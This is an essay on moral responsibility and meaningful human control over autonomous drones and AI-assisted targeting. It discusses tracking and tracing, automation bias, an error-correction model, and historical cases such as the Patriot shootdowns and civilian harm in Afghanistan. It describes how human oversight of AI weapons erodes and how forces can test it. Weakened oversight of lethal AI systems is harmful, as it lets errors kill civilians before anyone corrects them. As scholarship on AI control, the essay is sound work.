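Amy Sepinwall, of the Wharton School, objects that we can blame only those who can experience guilt. Guilt requires feelings, and corporations have none, so it makes no sense to blame them (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*). Sepinwall doesn't mean this to give corporations licence to do wrong. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, finds it paradoxical that corporations have the features that lead to blameworthy actions but lack the capacities for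 being angrily blamed. Shoemaker resolves the paradox by saying that there is more than one kind of responsibility.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess accept the demand for guilt and argue that collectives can meet it. As LeBar (2019) reports their view, a full moral agent must be able to act freely, recognise moral considerations and act on them, and have attitudes such as guilt and indignation. The collective itself must have these capacities; it is not enough that its members have them. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Björnsson and Hess argue that if corporate agents exist at all, such agents can have the capacities that go with guilt and that moral agency plausibly requires, in particular certain ways of knowing and of being moved. An organisation's expressions of sorrow therefore need not be what they call "mere crocodile tears".

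An armed force's equivalent of guilt would have to include a judgement that the force did wrong, not only that something went wrong. It would also have to move the force to make amends and change what it does next, at some sacrifice to itself. Much of what looks like guilt is concern for reputation. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the force also investigates strikes that no journalist or aid agency ever found out about, and compensates the families. If it does, it is not acting for the sake of its reputation. The equivalent of indignation would show in how the force responds to others' wrongs, for instance if it stops sharing target data with an ally that bombs markets.

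Sepinwall can insist that all this is still not guilt, because nobody feels anything. That may be decisive for a widow who wants somebody to feel what they have done. It matters much less for control, which depends on whether the force notices its wrongs and corrects them. If the objection succeeds, it counts against blaming the force but leaves open whether the force can use moral reasons to guide its weapons.

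### Whose values are they?

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä go further, arguing in a 2019 article that neither robots nor collective agents can be morally responsible. List cites the article as the contrary view. Their argument about robots relies on Alfred Mele's view that an agent's history matters as well as its present capacities. In Mele's example, Ann is a hard-working academic who has developed her own values over the years. Her colleague Beth is easy-going until their dean has her brainwashed overnight into sharing Ann's values. Afterwards the two reason alike and respond to the same facts, but Beth's devotion to work is not her own in the way that Ann's is. Engineers likewise install a robot's values, so even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would be in Beth's position.

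An armed force could be in that position too. A statute created it, politicians and founding officers gave it its purposes, and no earlier agent could have considered those purposes and rejected them.

The difficulty with this argument is that nobody chooses their first values, since children get theirs from parents and schools. Mele is troubled that Beth's new values bypassed her capacity to reflect on them and that she can't get rid of them. So one should ask whether a force can examine the values its founders gave it. Erskine thinks institutions can, through what she calls institutional learning. They review their actions and the results, compare these with their own values or with what others expect, and revise their rules, procedures and culture. A force that has argued over its doctrine for decades, and dropped parts of it, has a history more like Ann's. A new drone command may start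 with a contractor's doctrine and another service's target library. Until it has revised some of this for its own reasons, Hakli and Mäkelä's objection is a serious one in its case.

The table of channels is useful even to someone who thinks that only individuals, and never collectives, can be responsible. That person still needs to know whether a warning reaches someone in the force who can act on it.

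### Unable or unwilling

Suppose two armed forces have never called off a drone launch because of civilians. In one, villagers' warnings go to the mailbox of a unit that no longer exists. In the other, the duty officer gets each warning within five minutes, logs it and launches anyway.

The evaluator can distinguish the two forces by asking what each would have done if the villagers had warned of a crowded stadium. The force with the dead mailbox would still have launched, while the one with the prompt duty officer would probably have held back. The second force's records may also show that it postpones launches for bad weather or a minister's visit. This force can respond to reasons but gives little weight to a few villagers. The evaluator can estimate that weight by finding the number of expected deaths, or the length of delay, at which the force's decisions start to change.

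By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, the attentive but callous force passes and the one with the dead mailbox fails, although both have killed in the same way. Erskine stresses that calling something a moral agent means we can expect it to understand what morality requires, not that it is good. Because we can expect this of the callous force, it is also a fitter target for blame. A working telephone might be enough to fix the force with the dead mailbox. A better telephone would only give the callous force a fuller log, so its orders, promotions or commander would have to change.

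Fischer and Ravizza also claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to any reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. Many philosophers doubt this about people. In a drone unit, it is true of the equipment, since anyone who can recall a drone because an airliner has strayed into the area can recall it because of a school bus, with the same radio and the same button. But it may not be true of the authority to press the button. The duty officer may have standing permission to recall drones for the safety of aircraft but need a general's approval to do it for civilians. If the general can't be reached in time, the unit cannot react to the bus.

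An organisation can remove one of its own capacities by an administrative decision, which a person usually can't do. A force can disband the office that receives complaints, or move the power to cancel a launch up to a level that never answers in time, and then truthfully report that it had no way of knowing about a problem or no way of stopping the launch. When an evaluator finds that a force was unable to respond, the next step is to find out when it lost that ability and who made the decision. If the force made the decision itself, after its staff had warned of the consequences, the inability is evidence of how much weight it gives to civilians.

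A force that never had the capacity is a different matter. Knudsen, in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, points out that people also blame what he calls aberrant groups, which lack one or more of the capacities of a fully formed group agent. List and Pettit see a practical reason to do so, because holding a group responsible before it is quite fit for responsibility may prompt it to develop what it lacks. They compare this to the way parents treat teenagers. It is a reasonable way to treat a young army that has no legal advisers yet, but a poor reason to let that army release drones in the meantime.

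## Fourth test: does the weapon follow the force's reasons?

An armed force can pass the first three tests and still have drones that bomb surrendering soldiers, because its reasons may change what its officers do without changing what its drones do. A weapon follows a force's reasons if it would behave differently if the reasons were different. It doesn't have to understand them, just as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of the room without understanding it.

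Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into two conditions, tracking and tracing. They begin by arguing that having a person in the loop is not enough for control. Someone whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options that control requires.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the guidance control of the third test. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's mechanism, which was inside one person, beyond that person, borrowing from philosophers who hold that people think partly with things outside their heads. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone is part of the mechanism that produces the commander's action. We can then ask whether the commander and the drone together respond to reasons, and whether the mechanism they form is anybody's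 own, as Fischer and Ravizza asked about one person.

### Tracking

The word comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final and leave the room when Federer is about to beat Nadal. While you are away, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final between the same two players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, and switch off, sure that he is champion. Play resumes later and he does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

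Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the same of a weapon. If there were children at the target, the system should register them, and if there were none, it should register none. Probabilistic software can meet this condition if somebody sets a reasonable threshold for its reliability. The system must also follow the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that the attack does not happen when they have a reason to call it off.

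An image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and gave good results. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and the classifier was responding to the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone could fail in the same way. If most of the tanks in its training pictures stand on churned mud, it may score 98 per cent on a muddy test range by detecting the mud. An evaluator learns little from a single accuracy figure, and more from trials that change one thing at a time, such as the season, the paint or the angle of the sun.

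A force can also satisfy tracking by limiting where a weapon operates, without improving its software. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's road traffic example, a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists. Engineers can improve the car, or planners can give it a lane that cyclists never enter. A force takes the second approach when it confines a drone to open sea.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement. A thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit keeps an office at that temperature even when a colleague arrives whose medical condition requires a warmer room. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but the person who set it still controls it and has merely been forgetful. Wood adds that nothing in international law requires a weapon to track reasons.

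This is a fair point against demanding moral sensitivity from the device, but a weaker one against demanding it from the device and its users together. The arrangement responds to the reason if the host can turn the dial when the colleague walks in, but not if nobody can change the setting after early morning, as in one of Wood's variations. Calling this forgetfulness settles who is to blame, but the arrangement still fails to respond, and an evaluator needs to know both things.

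### Whose reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the weapon to track human reasons but leave open whose. The reasons can be those of a designer or legislator as well as the operator. They accept that these reasons may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage controls it and is therefore guilty of a deliberate unlawful attack.

This is too generous for an armed force. Suppose standing policy forbids attacks on food supplies. A brigade commander wants the northern road closed by Friday and sets a drone to attack lorries there. The sergeant who runs the crew knows from the morning's footage that half the lorries carry grain. The drone's confidence threshold is still the factory default, which its maker set low so that the drone would find plenty of targets in demonstrations. Whatever the drone attacks, it will follow some human's reasons,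 and the test is whether they are the force's.

Most of this can be resolved with French's decision structure. The policy is the force's, and the commander's order is the force's only so far as it fits the policy. The sergeant can't rewrite the order but can usually hold fire and report. This suggests a working rule that a weapon tracks the force when it follows the most restrictive instruction from anybody with the authority to restrict it. Under that rule, the drone leaves the grain lorries alone. If it attacks them, the commander has controlled the drone, but the force has not. If it attacks a bus because of the factory threshold, it has followed the reasons of somebody outside the force.

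An evaluator can change each instruction in an exercise, observe how the drones respond, and measure how long a new policy from headquarters takes to reach every drone in the field. If policy changes reach the drones only with the yearly software release, the drones may still be following the force's reasons from last year.

### Tracing

A drunk driver has lost control by the time of the crash, but we hold the driver responsible because the crash leads back to an earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want something similar for machines. What the system does must lead back to at least one human being who satisfies two conditions at the same time:

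- This person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may lead to.
- This person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what it does.

Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that take over when there is no time for the pilot to react. A pilot who never checked, or had somebody check, whether the system would still allow the right action may be responsible for a collision that nobody in the cockpit could prevent by then. Designers also have a duty to make such checks practicable. If the drone's manual doesn't cover how it responds to people with raised hands, a commander who launches it without asking has failed in the duty to check, and the manufacturer has failed in the duty to make checking practicable.

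Mark Roorda argued that NATO's targeting procedure is enough to keep autonomous weapons under control, because commanders who follow it will release the weapons only where they behave as intended, and commanders who don't are plainly culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that the responsible person need not be close to the attack in time or space. But they doubt that a procedure requiring commanders to understand a weapon and its circumstances ensures that they do. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before a launch. It includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance that the enemy will take over its software, the crew's training, and whether the staff could switch it off at once.

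Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case that suggests an organisation cannot meet the condition if none of its members does. The programmers know the weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that the commanders will take care of that. The commanders know that they are responsible but overrate the weapon. The understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires are both present in the organisation, but no single person has both, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

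Someone who believes in group agents may object that the force's understanding should count, because a staff that includes an engineer, a lawyer and a commander may understand a drone better than any of the three alone. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing mainly so that somebody is able and motivated to step in before things go wrong, and nobody is motivated to do so when the knowledge is split between two departments. Once the engineer explains the drone's limits to the commander, the commander has both parts of the knowledge, and the individual condition is met as well. That condition is harder to apply to a system too complex for one person to understand, such as a national air defence network. There, being "in a position to understand" has to mean having people to ask, and time to ask them before the launch.

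Diplomats have moved in the same direction. Wood quotes the 2025 draft of the Geneva expert group, which calls for a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use".

### A machine in the member's place

The duty roster in the second test showed how an organisation can control an act that one of its members carries out, by assigning the task and having a substitute ready. In List and Pettit's model of group control, the member controls whether he or she is the one who does it. An air force ensures that somebody patrols the valley tonight, and Captain Ortiz, who could have refused, flies the patrol. Both have control, and neither's control reduces the other's.

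If a drone replaces the captain, the group's half of the model survives and may even improve, since drones don't fall ill. The member's half disappears, because nobody is now in the captain's position to refuse. This removes a share of the responsibility and a check that the model implicitly relies on. A captain who is ordered to clear a road and finds a funeral procession on it will radio back to ask whether the force really wants this. If Captain Ortiz refuses an order, the next pilot on the roster may also have the same doubts or better ones, whereas the next drone has the same software and will make the same mistake.

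So a machine can carry out what the group has arranged, but it can't fully take over the member's part. Is it a member at all? Niël Conradie's *Autonomous Military Systems* (2023) treats such machines as parts of a larger military collective and argues that we can hold the collective responsible for what happens through them. An advantage of this view is that it doesn't require us to treat a drone as guilty. It also fits the conclusion of the second test, that a strike resulted from the force's launch even though the drone held no post.

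Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* adds a condition that makes this harder. A group of people can understand moral matters because its members can, and it can keep that understanding after machines take over some of their jobs. But on this view, a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires people in the right places. Officers at headquarters know that bombing prisoners is wrong. If the drone is out of radio contact, they can apply that knowledge to the launch but not to the strike. Conradie's collective would then answer for launching the drone, but it is less clear that it would answer for these soldiers' deaths.

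Storrs-Fox argues that blaming only the human members, as a group of their own, does not avoid the problem, because being the only humans in an organization does not make them a group agent. A company's left-handed employees are not a group agent, because only the company coordinates them, and they would not become one if machines replaced all their right-handed colleagues.

### What a commander controls

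Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander controls enough of what an autonomous weapon does to be responsible. The definition of control is also a kind of tracking, but here the outcome tracks an order instead of moral reasons. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order such that:

- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
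- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. The weapon does so, and would not have done so without the order, so the commander controls the bombing even though a machine carries it out. Now suppose the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region without radio contact and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular target. The commander doesn't control that bombing, since in similar situations the weapon would have found a different target or none. But the commander does control the risk, meaning the broader outcome in which the weapon is on patrol and bombs some targets or none.

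Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who holds two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Responsibility doesn't require bad intentions either. If the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to help an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die, the leader may not deserve blame but has to answer for taking the risk.

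These three claims cannot all be true: the commander doesn't control this particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for this particular bombing. Himmelreich rejects the third. Other philosophers weaken the definition of control, or hold that people can be responsible for outcomes that are a matter of luck.

The argument uses too broad an outcome. "Some targets or none" covers everything that could happen after a launch, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether to launch. By that measure, a commander who sets a search area of one square kilometre has no more control than one who sets fifty. The definition is more useful when applied to narrower outcomes. If the drone's settings reliably keep it inside the search area, the commander controls whether anything outside that area comes to harm. An evaluator can list which outcomes the settings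 guarantee.

Himmelreich assumes that commanders have separate domains, and leaves open what changes when many people decide together. In practice one officer sets the area, a second sets the types of target, and a third launches. If each can count on the others, each meets the definition, and otherwise perhaps none does. But the force can decide things that none of the three can, such as how many drones fly in a season, what error rate to tolerate and when to stop, so it has the most control over the pattern of its attacks.

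### A policy is not a killing

Critics of autonomous weapons will say that a force must control each killing rather than a pattern of killings, because each killing needs its own justification. The reason not to bomb the surrendering soldiers was that those particular people had put down their weapons at that moment. Nobody in the force knew this, and no policy could have included it. Telling the families that the force had its error rate under control doesn't address what happened to their sons. Campaigners at Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have asked for human control over "individual attacks", and some academics want a person to decide shortly before each one.

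Wood calls that standard a ban in disguise. It would outlaw missile defences that work without a human decision, and weapons that scatter many warheads, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions when the warheads scatter. Wood adds that lawyers use "attack" for larger operations as well as single strikes. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, meaningful control requires people in the policy loop.

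A weapon might recognise tanks by radar, engine noise and vibration but be unable to tell a tank from a bulldozer. A competent commander keeps it away from building sites, or uses it at night when farmers are unlikely to be driving. Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending". A commander who wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed has willed each strike that follows. Similarly, a soldier who throws a grenade into a house from which the enemy is firing controls the grenade without choosing where the fragments go. The argument assumes that commanders act in good faith and know their weapons, and it doesn't cover weapons that keep learning after launch.

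This works well for reasons that the force can know beforehand, such as the location of the building site or the farmers' habits, but badly for reasons that arise during the attack. Soldiers may surrender because a drone has found them, so no choice of time or place removes the possibility. Either the weapon or a person watching has to recognise the surrender and hold fire. The same applies to anyone the first strike has wounded. Policy control may therefore be enough for attacks on missiles or unmanned radar sets, which can't surrender, but not for attacks on infantry. For each type of target, an evaluator can list the reasons against attacking that could arise after launch, and ask what would respond to them.

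Some wrong deaths will still occur, and the critic is right that an error rate justifies none of them. But artillery has an error rate too, so anyone who objects to autonomous weapons only because of these deaths has to explain why artillery is acceptable. The best explanation is probably that the facts have far less time to change while a shell is in the air than while a drone searches. This difference is one of degree, and a force can reduce it.

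### Control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because some harms are nobody's fault and for the rest somebody further back, such as a designer or a regulator, is to blame. They think the real problem is machines that expose people to more risk than is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a control gap as a shortfall between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it ought to have or imitate. The definition covers people, machines and collectives. A drunk driver has a control gap from the moment the car moves off, even if nobody gets hurt. Likewise, an evaluator can find a control gap in a force that has not yet harmed the wrong person.

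They also distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an agent does, from enablers, who put the agent in a position to do it. An autonomous machine has enablers but no operators, while a collective has both. In a force that flies drones, the officers who set the drones' limits are therefore operators of the force and enablers of the drones. If they set bad limits because headquarters gave them only two hours' training, the fault can be traced to headquarters.

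They list four ways to close a gap. The first is to give the agent full moral agency, which nobody can currently do for a drone. The second is meaningful human control, for example a radio link to somebody who understands the drone and can correct it. The third is safety engineering, such as software that keeps the drone inside its box or a timer that disarms it. The fourth is to restrict where it may operate, perhaps by banning it from towns. These also apply to the force, where better human control may mean rearranging posts so that information reaches the people who need it.

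Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, because we forgive some failings that come with being human. So it isn't enough for a force to show that its drone makes fewer mistakes than a tired pilot. They say less about who decides what risk is acceptable. If the force alone decides, it can close any control gap by raising the level of risk it accepts.

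### How fast can a force correct its weapons?

Suppose a force's drones make 40 engagements a day, of which 2 per cent, or 0.8 a day, are wrong, meaning that the force would have forbidden them had it known the facts. Only one wrong engagement in four leads to a report, and three reports open a review. On average, the third report arrives after 15 days and 12 wrong engagements. The staff then need 14 days to find the fault, change the settings, test them and send them out. The drones keep flying during that time and make 11.2 more wrong engagements, so the force makes 23.2 in total before it corrects the problem.

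| Share of errors reported | Time to correct | Wrong before review | Wrong during correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in four | 14 days | 12 | 11.2 | 23.2 |
| One in four | 2 days | 12 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| All | 14 days | 3 | 11.2 | 14.2 |
| All | 2 days | 3 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

If *k* reports open a review, *r* is the share of errors that lead to a report, *e* is the number of wrong engagements a day and *T* is the number of days the correction takes, the expected total of wrong engagements is *k/r* + *eT*. The first term doesn't depend on *e*, so a force that flies half as many drones still makes 12 wrong engagements before the review, but over 30 days. Only more reporting or a lower threshold reduces that number. The second term grows with the pace of operations, so at 80 engagements a day the total rises to 34.4. These are averages, and there is about one chance in eleven that 20 wrong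 engagements will produce fewer than three reports.

In the first case the force notices its error and fixes it, so it controls its weapons in a real sense. But a collective can correct itself only as fast as its reports and paperwork allow. The correction takes 29 days, and in that time the drones make 1,160 engagements under settings that the force would have changed had it known.

Correcting the drones within two days is risky because it leaves little time for testing, and Directive 3000.09 requires a new review after a substantial change. A force can avoid this problem by grounding the drones before correcting them, since an order to ground them needs no testing. If the force grounds them on the day of the third report, the total falls to about 12. If analysts also check the footage of all 40 engagements every day, it falls to about three. These checks require the drones to transmit their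 footage, since a drone that dives on its target destroys its recordings.

Drones are in some ways easier for the force to control than human crews, and in other ways harder. Crews make mistakes for many different reasons, and retraining them may take months, while one change of settings can correct every drone overnight. After that correction, the force may control its drones better than it ever controlled its crews. Until then, the drones repeat the same mistake in every district, and the force lacks the warning it might get from a troubled crew member who asks the captain about it.

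*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap around military AI comes from deliberate or negligent institutional choices and is not inherent in the technology. The example supports this with respect to delay. The software produces the errors, but the force chose how many reports to wait for, whether villagers have a number to call, and whether the drones fly in the meantime.

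Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", in which people with the authority to decide would set out before a battle what an autonomous system may do, after working with it in simulations and exercises. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state what doctors may do once they can no longer decide for themselves. Simulators would slow down systems that act faster than people can follow, and speed up those that spend weeks doing very little. This could catch some faults before the first launch and so prevent some of the 12 errors, but it can't catch a fault that nobody thought to simulate. The analogy is also limited because commanders, unlike patients, would be deciding what may happen to other people's bodies.

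### When machines do the staff work too

In the cases so far, humans supplied the reasons and only the weapon was a machine. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, notes that AI use in targeting decisions seems to be increasing. Suppose one system sorts the footage and proposes targets, another estimates the civilian harm, a third drafts the order, and an officer approves it. The drone then carries out the order exactly. It seems to track the force's reasons perfectly, but those reasons came from machines.

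Wood thinks that a system that only recommends actions can threaten control more than a weapon that fires by itself. People tend to trust the system over their own judgement, look for evidence that it is right, and see the case as it was first presented to them. An officer who merely passes on the recommendation has left the decision to the system, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon has had to consider the place, the time and the likely bystanders.

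That contrast is slightly overstated. A bored captain can accept the default search box as thoughtlessly as a bored analyst accepts a target, and Wood grants that design and training influence whether a support system has this effect. The two cases also overlap in practice. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that autonomous weapons operate within complex systems of people and machines, so it is difficult to credit or blame the weapon alone for its accuracy.

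Storrs-Fox's condition is helpful here because it requires people in the right places, though Storrs-Fox leaves for later work which places these are. For a targeting staff, one reasonable answer is that each premise of the decision needs a person who could have judged it differently. Judging each premise takes time, and an officer who reviews 240 proposals in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each to check both what the object is and who lives next to it.

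A force can test whether its staff are still using their own judgement. It can add proposals it knows to be wrong to the queue and count how many the staff reject. For a sample of cases, it can also have officers write down their own estimate of civilian harm before they see the machine's. If the officers' estimates differ widely from the machine's when they work alone, but match whenever they see the machine's first, they are approving its proposals without judging the harm for themselves.

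Whether control is still human then depends on which tasks people have kept. Those who chose the systems and set the aims still control the policy, provided that they find out when it goes wrong. But a force may automate the detection of errors too. Suppose that in the earlier example a program sorts the complaints and wrongly closes three out of four as duplicates. The share of errors that leads to a report drops from one in four to one in sixteen, and the number of wrong engagements before the review rises from 12 to 48. By then 60 days have passed, and every officer may sincerely believe that the drones are doing what the force wants.

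### Signs of failure

An evaluator can pick any setting on a deployed weapon, such as the confidence threshold, and ask who chose it and why. If the answer is "It came like that", the weapon is following its maker's reasons. A good answer gives a person, a date and a reason, such as "A major raised the threshold in March because tractors were out ploughing."

The test should also check whether a change in the force's policy reaches its weapons. If headquarters banned attacks on a type of vehicle in the spring and drones were still attacking it in the summer, the drones were following the old policy. Forces usually know when they signed an order, but fewer know when the last drone received it. Without a record of this, a force can't know which of its policies its drones are following.

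Interviews reveal the split that worries Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, between the people who understand a weapon and the people who answer for it. The evaluator asks the engineers who answers for the drone's mistakes, and asks the commanders what kinds of mistake it makes. If the engineers point to the commanders, and the commanders say only that the drone is very reliable, the force has failed on tracing, however many people have signed off on the drone.

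It is also a bad sign when a force doubles its launches without adding anybody to check the results, or when it learns of its errors mainly from journalists. A claimed error rate of zero deserves the most suspicion, because it may only mean that nobody is reporting errors. Approvals can also become so quick and uniform that they no longer involve a decision. Crews who have watched an automatic system be right for months may stop questioning it, a problem that became well known after the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003. If the records show that approvals take eight seconds on average and that nobody has refused one since the spring, the force has very little control, even though a person is in the loop.

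## How armed forces have responded to lethal error

Most of the signs of failure described so far are visible only to someone with access to a force's logs and staff. The public record also provides evidence, because armed forces have often killed the wrong people and then had years to respond. The relevant evidence of control is whether the force noticed its error and changed. Punishment is a separate matter, since a force can court-martial someone without changing its procedures, or the reverse.

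### Responsive adjustment

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. Hours before take-off, airline staff had changed a coordinate in the computerised route without telling the pilots. Nobody meant to harm the passengers, so a theory based only on intentions has trouble holding the company responsible. *The Principle of Responsive Adjustment in Corporate Moral Responsibility* (French, 1984) uses the case to explore the principle that we can hold an agent morally accountable for behaviour that caused unintended harm if the agent doesn't then take corrective measures to avoid repeating it.

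Under this principle, an army that bombs a wedding by mistake and goes on choosing its targets in the same way must answer for the first bombing as well as the next one. This doesn't mean that it intended to kill the guests at the first wedding, because its later conduct can't change what it intended at the time.

French's principle can also clear an agent of moral responsibility. The electronics company Sharp once published a false advertisement because no technically qualified person had checked the copy. After its prosecution, Sharp made technical staff check advertisements before publication, which seems enough under the principle to clear it of moral responsibility for the original mistake. This is too lenient for armed forces. A headquarters that bombs a clinic because nobody looked at a map was careless, even if it introduces map checks afterwards. The principle is therefore better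 used to add to a force's responsibility than to reduce it. A force's correction of its own error is also evidence that it meets the third test, since it shows that the force is receptive and reactive to at least one reason.

Armed forces can get around the principle in several ways. A force can avoid finding out what its strikes did, because the principle doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't know it caused harm. It can describe the error so narrowly that the correction covers only one village. Or it can change its procedures and change them back once attention fades, since the principle doesn't specify how long a correction must last.

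### Afghanistan from 2009

Neta Crawford's *Accountability for Killing* (2013), a study of civilian deaths in America's wars after 2001, is largely a response to the excuse that mistakes, such as a strike on the wrong house, happen in every war. Crawford treats the military as an imperfect moral agent. One such strike may be an accident, but when the same rules and tactics produce similar deaths month after month, the organisation can foresee them and is responsible for the pattern, even if every soldier followed the rules and wished the victims no harm.

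In August 2008, an air strike on the Afghan village of Azizabad killed about 90 civilians by the UN's count. US forces at first admitted to a handful and later accepted about 30. The commander, General David McKiernan, tightened the rules that September. On 4 May 2009, American aircraft bombed the village of Granai, and estimates of civilian deaths range from 26 to 140. General Stanley McChrystal took command in June and issued a new tactical directive on 2 July. It required leaders to limit air strikes and artillery fire on homes, and to weigh what they might gain against the civilians they might kill. Troops under fire from a house were to consider withdrawing, but they could still call for a strike to save their lives when they had no other option.

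According to commonly cited UN counts, foreign troops and the Afghan forces they supported killed about 830 civilians in 2008, 600 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Total civilian deaths rose in those years because insurgents killed more civilians.

The fall in deaths has other possible explanations besides the directive. The number of foreign troops roughly doubled between early 2009 and late 2010, and a patrol with other troops nearby has less need of air support. The figures for 2009 also combine six months under the old rules, including Granai, with six under the new ones. But the fall was concentrated in deaths from air strikes, which dropped from about 550 in 2008 to 170 in 2010. Deaths from everything else these forces did, such as night raids and shootings at checkpoints, hardly changed, from about 280 to 270. A general improvement in care, or a general lull in the fighting, would probably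 have reduced both. The directive very likely explains a good part of the fall, though the counts can't show how much.

Weeks later, on 4 September 2009, a German colonel near Kunduz had American jets bomb two fuel tankers that insurgents had hijacked. The strike killed around a hundred people, many of them villagers who had come to collect fuel. The restrictions on bombing homes did not cover the tankers because they were stuck on a sandbank in a river, away from any houses.

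After McChrystal lost his command in June 2010, his successor, General David Petraeus, kept the main restrictions and told subordinate commanders not to add their own. By the first test, this suggests that the aim belonged to the force rather than to McChrystal alone.

The directive was written for people who could use judgment, so a force would have to translate it into settings for a searching drone. The drone's case is easier in one respect. Many of the air strikes that killed Afghan civilians were meant to rescue soldiers under fire. When a drone operates alone, there are no soldiers to rescue, so if it holds fire over a village, the force usually loses only a target.

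### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can recommend targets for its crew to approve or, in its automatic mode, fire unless somebody stops it. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, the battery had no data link to its neighbours, and the crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, another Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

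The British inquiry, published in 2004, found several contributing factors and no single cause. The factors included the software's broad criteria for recognising such missiles, the rules for firing in self-defence, the crew's training and the identification equipment. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which reported in early 2005, criticised operating the system largely automatically, with crews who learned to trust it. It wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

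The force had seen its identification equipment work badly in exercises before the war, but no one had fixed it, and no one had prepared the crews to face thousands of allied flights for every Iraqi missile. Suppose the software mistakes one allied flight in ten thousand for a missile. Over 40,000 flights it will raise four false alarms, and if the enemy fires ten missiles in that time, more than a quarter of all alarms will be for friendly aircraft. A crew that has trained mainly against simulated missile attacks will expect nearly every alarm to be real.

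By later accounts, the force responded to the loss of the Tornado by requiring batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which should have put a human decision before every shot. On 2 April, however, a headquarters thought it saw an incoming missile and ordered launchers to be made ready while the system was still in automatic mode. The system then fired without a separate order. If that is right, the correction covered the launchers' standby setting but overlooked the automatic firing mode.

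Conditions here were close to the best possible for responsiveness, because the victims were the force's own pilots and those of its closest ally, and a government could demand answers. But a second fatal error came ten days after the first, and the two official reports took about 14 and 22 months. The deeper changes to software and training came even later.

### The American plan of 2022

McChrystal's directive applied to one war, but in August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which applied to all its wars. Just Security attributes the plan to damning press reports about botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and to pressure from civil society. The best known of those strikes took place in Kabul on 29 August 2021, when a drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after its operators had followed an aid worker's car for hours.

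The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, traces the plan to nine studies published between 2013 and 2022. Congress had also required the department to put a senior civilian in charge of policy on civilian casualties. The department named one in October 2018, ordered the drafting of a policy in January 2020 and issued the policy in December 2023. Most of those five years went into turning an already accepted reason into an instruction, because the drafters weren't waiting for evidence.

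The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by September 2025. Its main creations were:

- teams at the combatant commands, the large headquarters that direct American operations, to assess civilian harm and study the civilian surroundings of targets
- a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, to give the commands training and analysis
- a common database for reports of harm
- a steering committee of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs

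About 200 people worked on this, according to ProPublica. Some of their work would have opened the kind of channels that count under the third test. The army revived a school for red teams, whose members challenge the staff's view of a target. The headquarters for special operations raids developed training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. One action would have made intelligence and operations staffs use the same words for the same degree of certainty, so that an analyst and an officer would understand "probable" the same way. The inspector general doubted that the department's steps would achieve this.

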